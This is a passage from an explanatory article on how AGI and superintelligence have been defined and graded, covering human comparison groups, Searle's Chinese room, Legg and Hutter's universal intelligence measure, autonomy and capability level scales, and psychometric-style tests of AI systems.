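Researchers have chosen several groups:

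| Comparison group | Where it appears | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A typical human | "High-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys | Carry out most professions at least as well |
| Adults who finished secondary school | Burnell and colleagues | Score above the median on all ten faculties |
| A well-educated adult | Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition of AGI | Match the adult's versatility and proficiency |
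| Adults who have the relevant skill | Morris and colleagues | Reach at least the median on most cognitive tasks |
| The best professionals in each field | "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", a term from forecasting | Match or exceed them at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Adults who finished secondary school are a sensible comparison group for testing attention or memory, which everyone uses, but would be a poor one for testing surgery. Morris and colleagues deal with this by changing the group from task to task, so that a machine's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

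A machine that matched the best professional in every field would have a wider range of abilities than anyone who has ever lived, since the best tax lawyer is unlikely to be a good cellist or to know much about bridges. It still might not match humanity as a whole. Nobody can design an airliner alone; it takes thousands of specialists who divide the work and correct one another. One machine that equalled any of them might need years to do what they do together in months. Thousands of copies might do it faster if they could coordinate.

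People can disagree about whether the same machine has reached the human level because they compare it with different groups of humans. A system that drafts a decent contract, explains a rash and translates a menu may satisfy someone who compares it with an ordinary adult, but it will fall short on all three tasks for someone who compares it with the best lawyer, doctor and translator.

### Searle's Chinese room

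All these criteria concern what a machine does. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that correct behaviour is not enough for understanding. He rejected "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Researchers at Yale had a program that answered questions about stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program, like a person, could answer that he did not. Its supporters said it understood the story.

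Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and passing certain symbols back. Unknown to Searle, the three batches are background knowledge, a story about a hamburger, and questions about the story, and the symbols he passes back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the story.

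The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes on scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that someone could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. That person would then contain the whole system but would still not understand Chinese.

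Others replied that this would put two minds in one head. If someone asks the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast, the answer will come from whatever memories and tastes the program supplies, not from what Searle ate. So if running the program does create understanding, someone other than Searle has it, and his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. The reply shows that the step from "Searle does not understand" to "nothing understands" needs a further argument, though it does not show that the second mind exists.

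Other critics accept that the room understands nothing and propose a better machine. One suggestion is a robot with cameras and arms, which could connect the word "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send in more symbols, such as a strip of digits, for the person in the room to process. Another suggestion is a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a person opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes arranged like those nerves, and thought it obvious that the pipes would understand nothing. It is less obvious that understanding would be lost if surgeons replaced the nerve cells in someone's brain one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, and it is hard to say at which cell the understanding would stop.

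Critics have also asked how anyone knows that other people understand Chinese, if not from what they say and do. Turing had made this point thirty years earlier, in reply to a surgeon who said that a machine must write a sonnet and feel the emotions behind it. Turing argued that by that standard, people could be sure only of their own thinking, so they follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how people detect it.

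Searle's argument is still disputed, but level schemes can be used without settling it. He stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a machine without understanding in his sense would score the same on any test of its answers as a machine with it. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness and humanlike understanding out of their definition because science has no agreed method for telling whether a machine has them. Burnell and colleagues likewise measure what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. In everyday use, people also say that someone doesn't understand a subject when that person fails on an unfamiliar question, and researchers can test machines for that kind of understanding.

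### A measure with no human ceiling

Intelligence can be measured without using people as the standard. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

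An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward represents the goal, as treats do in training a dog. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receives a reward of 1 for each right guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and zero or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best plan is always to guess one. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent player will notice and change its guess.

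An agent's universal intelligence is its reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Some such weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones in the spirit of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

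Suppose only two environments exist, both versions of the coin game. In the first, the coins always land heads, and its shortest program is 3 bits long, which gives it a weight of 1/8. In the second, the coins are fair, and its shortest program is 6 bits long, which gives it a weight of 1/64. (Real programs would be much longer.) The column "Score A" uses these weights.

| Player | Average reward, always heads | Average reward, fair coins | Score A | Score B |
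|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| Always guesses two heads | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.129 | 0.047 |
| Learns from the results | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.126 | 0.071 |

The learner loses a little in both games while it finds out which one it is playing, so its score is 0.95 ÷ 8 + 0.45 ÷ 64, or about 0.126. The player that always guesses two heads scores slightly higher because that guess happens to suit the simpler game. With more environments, such as a game in which the coins always land tails, always guessing heads would work less well overall and the learner would score higher. The measure therefore favours generality, and in particular quick learning, which the AI researcher François Chollet later made the centre of another definition of intelligence.

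The formula doesn't refer to people. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), also by Legg and Hutter, describes a range from very simple learning agents up to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Humans would fall somewhere in between, at a point with no special importance.

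Nobody can calculate the score. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether such a program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the measure is incomputable. Because the original measure can't be used directly to test real agents, researchers have looked for substitutes, including a version of complexity that also counts how long the program takes to run. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a way to estimate the score.

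The score also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Every language makes some things short to write and others long. "Score B" in the table uses a language in which the fair game takes 3 bits and the always-heads game takes 6. With this score, the two players with fixed habits change places, although neither plays differently.

For many purposes this choice hardly matters, because switching languages changes the complexity of anything by no more than a fixed number of bits. In sequence prediction, a poor choice adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that agents that act have no such protection. They constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to a trap, an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular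 policy but gives no reward ever again after any departure from it. AIXI then has good reason not to depart, so it never finds out whether the trap is real. Choosing the reference machine in this way can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any policy that a computer can carry out arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

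These machines are deliberately perverse, and choosing a more natural one might avoid the problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. But no choice is generally accepted, and one made for convenience would still favour some agents over others.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. An agent that did well in these simple environments and failed in all the others would lose very little, which is odd for a measure of how well something copes with a wide range of conditions. Universal intelligence is therefore most useful as proof that a definition of intelligence need not mention people, but it cannot be used to measure how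 far a particular machine is above or below them.

### Beyond the human level

In 1965, Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, gave the classic argument that machines could go far beyond people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

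The argument depends on how much each machine improves on the one before. If every generation is 10 percent better than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as good as the original. If the first improvement is 10 percent and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total improvement never gets much above 21 percent. Better designs may also have to wait for experiments and new chips, which would slow an explosion but might not prevent it. But Good asked for more than the argument needs. A machine that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else could start the process, which is why some forecasters watch for the automation of AI research rather than for AGI.

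Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a mind could exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would finish a 2,000-hour working year's work in two hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now, including companies and scientific communities. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. More time would not enable a dog to follow a proof, and a quality superintelligence might have ideas that are equally out of reach for people. Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually create the other two.

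Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If so, Astra gives him some of the benefit of speed without any advantage in quality. But this is the impression of one user, who is an experienced researcher. For someone who cannot program, Astra does things they could not do in any amount of time without first learning to program.

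Forecasters need definitions that let them tell when a machine has reached a given level. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defines expert-dominating AI as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, an AI must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

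Chess has a numerical rating scale, so this can be calculated. If a typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500 and the world's best player about 2,850, the gap is 350 points. A superintelligent player would need to exceed the best player by twice that gap, which means a rating of 3,550. The strongest programs are rated around 3,600, though mostly from games against other programs. Few other activities have such a scale. It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be twice as far ahead of the best novelist as that novelist is ahead of the median one, and some tasks, such as adding up a bill, leave no room to be much better than a competent person.

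Legg sets a lower threshold for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI would cover everything that human minds have achieved, including the work of an Einstein or a Mozart, and superintelligence would go beyond that. A minimal AGI might already calculate, translate and recall facts better than any person, since the term requires only that it can do what a typical person can.

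Agüera y Arcas, of Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, because they saw no reason why people should be the most intelligent things possible. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point."

This is a good reason not to expect machines to stop at the human level. Chess programs kept improving after they beat the world champion, and the human level has no special status in the mathematics of universal intelligence. But a point can be arbitrary on a scale of intelligence and still have large consequences. An employer choosing between a person and a machine needs to know which does the job better, and in Good's argument the intelligence explosion begins when machines become better at designing machines than the people who do it now.

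## Which scales of levels have been proposed, and what does each one measure?

A scale of levels can show how far a machine has come towards AGI, provided people know what the scale measures, whereas a definition of AGI only shows whether the machine has reached it. Some scales rank machines by how well they perform or how many kinds of task they can do. Others rank them by how much they do without human help or by how they learn, and several combine these measures.

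### Levels of control

Engineers graded automation long before anyone graded AGI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for undersea teleoperation, in which a person at the surface controls a machine under water. In the wording that researchers usually quote, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
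2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

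These levels measure two things: levels 2 to 6 reduce the person's part in the decision, and levels 7 to 9 reduce what the person is told afterwards. They do not measure the quality of the computer's decisions, so a faulty thermostat that ignored its owner would be at level 10. In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues proposed grading four kinds of work separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A satellite navigation system does most of the first three but leaves the driving to a person.

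The best-known descendant is the scale for self-driving cars from SAE International, an engineering society. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the car has one automated aid. At level 2 it combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, though the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

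Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) base their autonomy levels on this scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The levels run from A.0, a system that acts only as its user dictates, to A.5, one that does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Waymo's driverless cars at A.4 and the 2022 version of ChatGPT at A.2. They do not think developers should generally aim for A.5, because the user loses control of the system.

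### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues modeled their ranking of ability on the levels of driving automation. Their table has two axes, performance and generality. In a 2025 revision, they renamed level 4, which they had called "virtuoso".

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
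| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that followed simple rules | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
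| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved; this would be superintelligence |

A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The examples date mainly from 2023. Three years later, OpenAI's president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, Fried reported.

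Six principles guided the design:

1. Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to mark.
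6. Define the stages on the way to AGI, not just an endpoint.

The sixth principle allows rival definitions of AGI to be placed at different levels of one scale. Morris and colleagues match the emerging level to Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already general intelligences. Legg's and Shanahan's definitions fit the competent level, as does a test from Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, fits better at the exceptional level. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what a machine can do but apply the term to different levels.

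The comparison with self-driving is imperfect because the driving levels divide a single task between a person and a car, while the DeepMind table ranks how well a system does many tasks. A car at level 4 does not have to drive better than one at level 2 with an attentive owner. Morris and colleagues point out that a car at driving level 5 would probably be only a level 4 or 5 narrow AI in their table. The driving scale also ends with a car that can handle every road and all weather, whereas the list of cognitive tasks has no end.

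The percentiles therefore mean little until people agree on a list of tasks. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a machine reaches the 90th percentile on six of them, falls between the 50th and 90th on three, and is below the 50th on one. The machine is expert if "most tasks" means more than half, competent if it means nine out of ten, and only emerging if it means all ten. Adding ten more tasks like the one it failed would make it emerging even by the loosest rule, because it would reach the 50th percentile on only nine out of 20.

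Morris and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They do not propose a test or specify which tasks should count. They also leave open what share of the tasks a machine must pass, though they expect it to be very high but below 100 percent. They want testers to keep adding tasks, so a machine could lose a level without getting any worse. For now, the table is useful for describing disagreements about a machine's level but cannot settle them.

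Even with an agreed list, a system's rating may not match what users get from it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But they say it may be only competent in practice, because most users don't know how to write the instructions needed to get its best pictures.

The table also has only one cell for everything above the best humans. This may soon matter, because requiring safeguards at each step beyond that level would first require someone to define the steps. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence and to require safeguards before each step up.

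### Degrees of generality

With only two columns, the DeepMind table treats generality almost as a yes-or-no question. AlphaGo could play only Go, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well, but both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and propose six:

| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
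| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's cars |
| G.3 | Tasks that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

By these definitions, AlphaZero would be at G.2, one level above AlphaGo. The finer scale also shows that a more autonomous system can be less general. Waymo's cars rank two levels above the early ChatGPT on autonomy but one level below it on generality.

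The extra levels still require a task list, since nobody can tell whether a system covers "the majority" of domains without counting them. The standard of performance also drops from mastery at G.1 and G.2 to successful operation at G.3. A chatbot that is mediocre at everything can therefore outrank a program that is unbeatable at one game. That is reasonable for a measure of breadth, but it means a generality level should always come with a performance level.

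### The machine's role and the user's role

Morris and colleagues base their separate autonomy scale on the AI's role, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role.

| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Example | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Sketching with a pencil | | |
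| 1 | Tool | Checking grammar | Operator | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Consultant | Summarising documents | Collaborator | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| 3 | Collaborator | Training at chess | Consultant | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Expert | Advancing scientific discovery | Approver | SWE-agent, which fixes faults in software |
| 5 | Agent | An autonomous personal assistant | Observer | The AI Scientist, which does machine-learning research |

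The words "consultant" and "collaborator" appear on both scales but in opposite order, because one scale names the AI's role and the other names the user's. When the AI is the consultant, a person asks it for advice, but when the user is the consultant, the AI does the work and consults the user.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model and its tools stay the same at every level. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2, the user and agent divide the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over at any point. At level 3, the agent plans and does most of the work but asks which topics to pursue. The user can comment on the result but not edit it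 directly. At level 4, the agent stops only when it needs something like a password or approval of its proposed format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off switch.

The example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision and not just a result of ability. A designer can make a strong model wait for permission at every step or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. A higher level is also not necessarily better. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and for users who are building a skill, because the user still does the planning at that level.

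The proposed test, however, would measure an agent's ability along with its design, which the scale was meant to separate. A tester would first run the agent with no help and, if it failed, gradually add human involvement until it reached a set success rate. The least involvement that was enough would determine its level. But an agent can need help either because its designers made it stop and ask or because it isn't good enough to finish alone, and the test would give both agents the same level.

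### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed employees its own scale in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* describes the last four. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Agents can spend several days taking actions for a user, innovators can come up with innovations, and an organization-level AI can do the work of an entire organization. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second, and called the scale a work in progress.

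The stages describe different kinds of things. "Chatbot" is mainly a type of product, one that people talk to. "Reasoner" is a level of ability. "Agent" is partly ability and partly a matter of how long the designers let the system run and which tools they give it. "Innovator" refers to the value of the system's output, and "organization" to the amount of work it does. A company could move a model from the first stage to the third by improving the software around it, even if the model solved problems no better than before.

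The word "agent" adds to the difficulty because it has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI uses it for the third of its five stages, Morris and colleagues for their highest level of autonomy, and Feng and colleagues for systems at all five of their levels.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that none of the levels is called AGI, although OpenAI's founding mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman later presented this as an advantage. In a January 2025 interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to each of the five levels. He hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of progress. They do so only loosely, because only the second level compares the machine with a specific group of people, and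 the published descriptions don't specify how original an innovation has to be.

### Scales for science and law

A scale for a single field can be more concrete. King proposes six levels of autonomy for AI systems that do science:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Calculations and searches on request | All the science |
| 1: Task | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
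| 2: Workflow | Several connected tasks, perhaps including hypotheses | Select, approve and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates its model | Set the question and the permitted actions |
| 4: Research programme | Forms its own smaller questions within a broad field | Set goals, resources and ethical limits |
| 5: Open-ended | Finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

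By these descriptions, the yeast robot Adam fits level 3, since it chose and ran its own experiments. The much newer Robin fits level 2, because people did its laboratory work. Robin can handle a far wider range of biology, which King's scale does not measure. King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, reliability and the importance of the discoveries, since a level 3 system may make a more important discovery than a level 5 system whose work is trivial or incorrect.

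Other scales for science give one system very different levels, so a level means little unless the scale is named. The AI Scientist, which appeared in 2024, generates an idea for machine-learning research, runs the code, writes a paper and reviews it. Feng and colleagues put it at level 5 of 5. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at level 4 on a scale that ranks systems higher if they use their results to decide what to do next. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because people still have to verify its findings and decide whether to accept them. These ratings are compatible, since a system can run without help and still produce work that people need to check.

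*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) recommends levels 3 and 4, rather than the highest level, full autonomy, for large national facilities that many research teams share. It calls full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk there because failures are expensive and every team's experiment is different.

Some of these scales change what they measure partway up. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) has seven levels. At level 4 a system works autonomously in one area of law, at level 5 in all areas, and at level 6 it is superhuman. The step from 4 to 5 adds generality, and the step from 5 to 6 adds performance. A system that was superhuman at tax law but couldn't handle any other area of law would have no clear place on the scale. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) has a similar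 problem, because its upper levels combine the ability to work without people with a standard of skill that rises from a master's student to a professor and finally beyond humans.

### Ranking machines by how they learn

In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis ranked machines by learning power to avoid having to define intelligence. In their ranking, machines at a higher level can learn functions that machines at a lower level cannot.

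| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation, which learns nothing new | A thermostat |
| 1 | Rules that programmers write | Deep Blue |
| 2 | Learning from examples with the right answers attached | A program that recognises faces |
| 3 | Learning without a trainer | AlphaGo |
| 4 | Many agents interacting, sometimes including people | Human-computer chess teams |
| 5 | Creativity without a human team | None in 2019 |
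| 6 | Thinking, understanding and consciousness | None in 2019 |

Deep Blue is near the top of DeepMind's narrow column because it played better chess than almost any human. It is near the bottom of this table because it only followed rules and searched through moves, so it could not have learned anything else.

The principle does not hold at every level. Levels 2 and 3 differ in where the feedback comes from, which need not change what a machine can eventually learn. AlphaGo used both methods. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that it learned from professional games and from playing itself. Level 4 is about how many agents work together, and level 6 is consciousness, which is not obviously something a machine learns.

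Denning and Lewis suggest that human intelligence may not be computable, partly because no machine had reached the top two levels by 2019. But that shows only what people had built by then. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so machines have probably now reached level 5.

### Three systems on three scales

The effect of choosing a scale is easiest to see by comparing three systems with different purposes. The learning assistant is the chess engine Stockfish, used by someone who practises against it and then goes over the games. The literature system is Gemini Deep Research, which shows the user a plan, searches the web and writes a report. The coding agent is SWE-agent, which receives a description of a fault in a program, then finds and changes the relevant code. The comparison uses the last two systems as they were in mid-2025, when Feng and colleagues classified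 them.

| Scale | Stockfish as a chess trainer | Gemini Deep Research | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (Morris and colleagues) | 5 | Below 5 | Below 5 |
| Autonomy (Morris and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The ratings for Stockfish's performance, the autonomy of chess training, and the user's role with Deep Research and SWE-agent come straight from the two papers. Morris and colleagues also put summarising documents at autonomy level 2, which is close to what Deep Research does. The other ratings follow from the definitions. Neither Deep Research nor SWE-agent outperformed every human at its work, so both were below level 5 on performance. SWE-agent leads the work while a person gives guidance, which matches the description of autonomy level 4. It could arguably be at level 2, where Morris and colleagues put code-generating models,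 because a person still has to start it. That would put Stockfish first on this scale and increase the disagreement with the bottom row.

Stockfish ranks first on performance because no human can beat it. It ranks second on Morris and colleagues' scale, which measures how the user and the program share the activity, because each makes half the moves in a practice game. It ranks last on Feng and colleagues' scale, which measures how much happens without the user. In such a game, very little does, since the program waits for the learner to move or to ask for analysis.

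So two systems can rank differently even on two scales that both measure autonomy. Stockfish rates low on the last scale because the learner still has to play, which is also why it is useful for practice. It would reach level 5 only if it played both sides while the learner watched.

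## How is general ability tested, and how did the systems of 2026 score?

To place a general system on the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed, researchers must choose tasks and test the system on them. Some borrow tasks from the intelligence tests that psychologists give to people. Others measure how quickly the system learns something unfamiliar, or give it a job that someone would otherwise pay a person to do. Scores can differ greatly depending on the choice, as when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on a test of learning and about 21 percent on a test of freelance work.

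### Scores from human psychology

For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and looked at which results correlate. For example, someone who is good at remembering a list of words is usually good at remembering a list of numbers, which suggests that both tasks use the same ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came from statistical analysis of such patterns, divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and each of those into narrower ones. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it to some degree.

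*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to machines. It divides the score equally among ten abilities, so a machine that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100 percent. Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
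| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind while using it) | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, as a percentage | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have replaced both models, so the totals are out of date, but the table still shows how uneven an ability profile can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which means learning from recent experience and retaining it. A language model's weights do not change while people use it, so a correction a user makes on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless other software saves it and gives it to the model again.

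Hendrycks and colleagues specify what to test but do not supply a fixed exam. They suggest using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for, but two testers could reach different totals for the same model. They also chose equal weights to reward breadth. A deaf person could lose most of the marks for hearing, but this would not mean that part of their mind was missing.

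### How much should one weakness cost?

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system that scores 50 on every ability has the same average as one that scores 100 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The first might be a mediocre assistant for almost any job, while the second might be brilliant at mathematics but unable to remember the problem it was given.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine n scores, s₁ to sₙ:

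AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down more. When p is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean instead, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. No single value of p is obviously right, so the final "coherence" score is the average result over all values from −1 to 1. Fourati replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number, because some of the calculations would otherwise be impossible.

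| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on everything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 on half, 20 on half | 50 | 45 | 40 | 32 | about 40 |
| 100 on half, 0 on half | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | about 12 |

Fourati calculates a coherence score of 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. GPT-5's score is low mostly because it got zero for storing memories. Raising that zero to 10 out of 100 would add one point to its ordinary average but double its coherence score to about 48. The ordinary average hides a missing ability, while the coherence score can depend mostly on whether a system gets zero or a few marks on its worst test.

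Fourati supports the stricter measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent. GPT-5's score of 24 on the stricter measure is closer to those results than its ordinary average is. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to agree. An easier set of puzzles would have matched the ordinary average.

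It is better to choose a rule based on whether the work needs all the abilities at once. A translator who hears poorly but reads well can still translate books. Someone who runs a building project for six months needs to remember what the client said in the first week, and being good at mathematics does not make up for forgetting it.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell and colleagues' ten-faculty profile reports each faculty separately, so it needs no averaging rule. Under their protocol, published in March 2026, testers should keep the tasks private, since a model may have been trained on the answers to public ones. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Testers should use several tasks in different formats for each faculty, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score, for people as well as machines.

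Testing people and machines under the same conditions is difficult. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches, not how much it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness.

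The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper are of hypothetical systems. They found good existing tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the testing of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They say researchers still need to find out how a weakness in one faculty affects a system's work outside the test. A machine in the bottom tenth for attention might fail at air traffic control but translate menus well.

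### Learning an unfamiliar game

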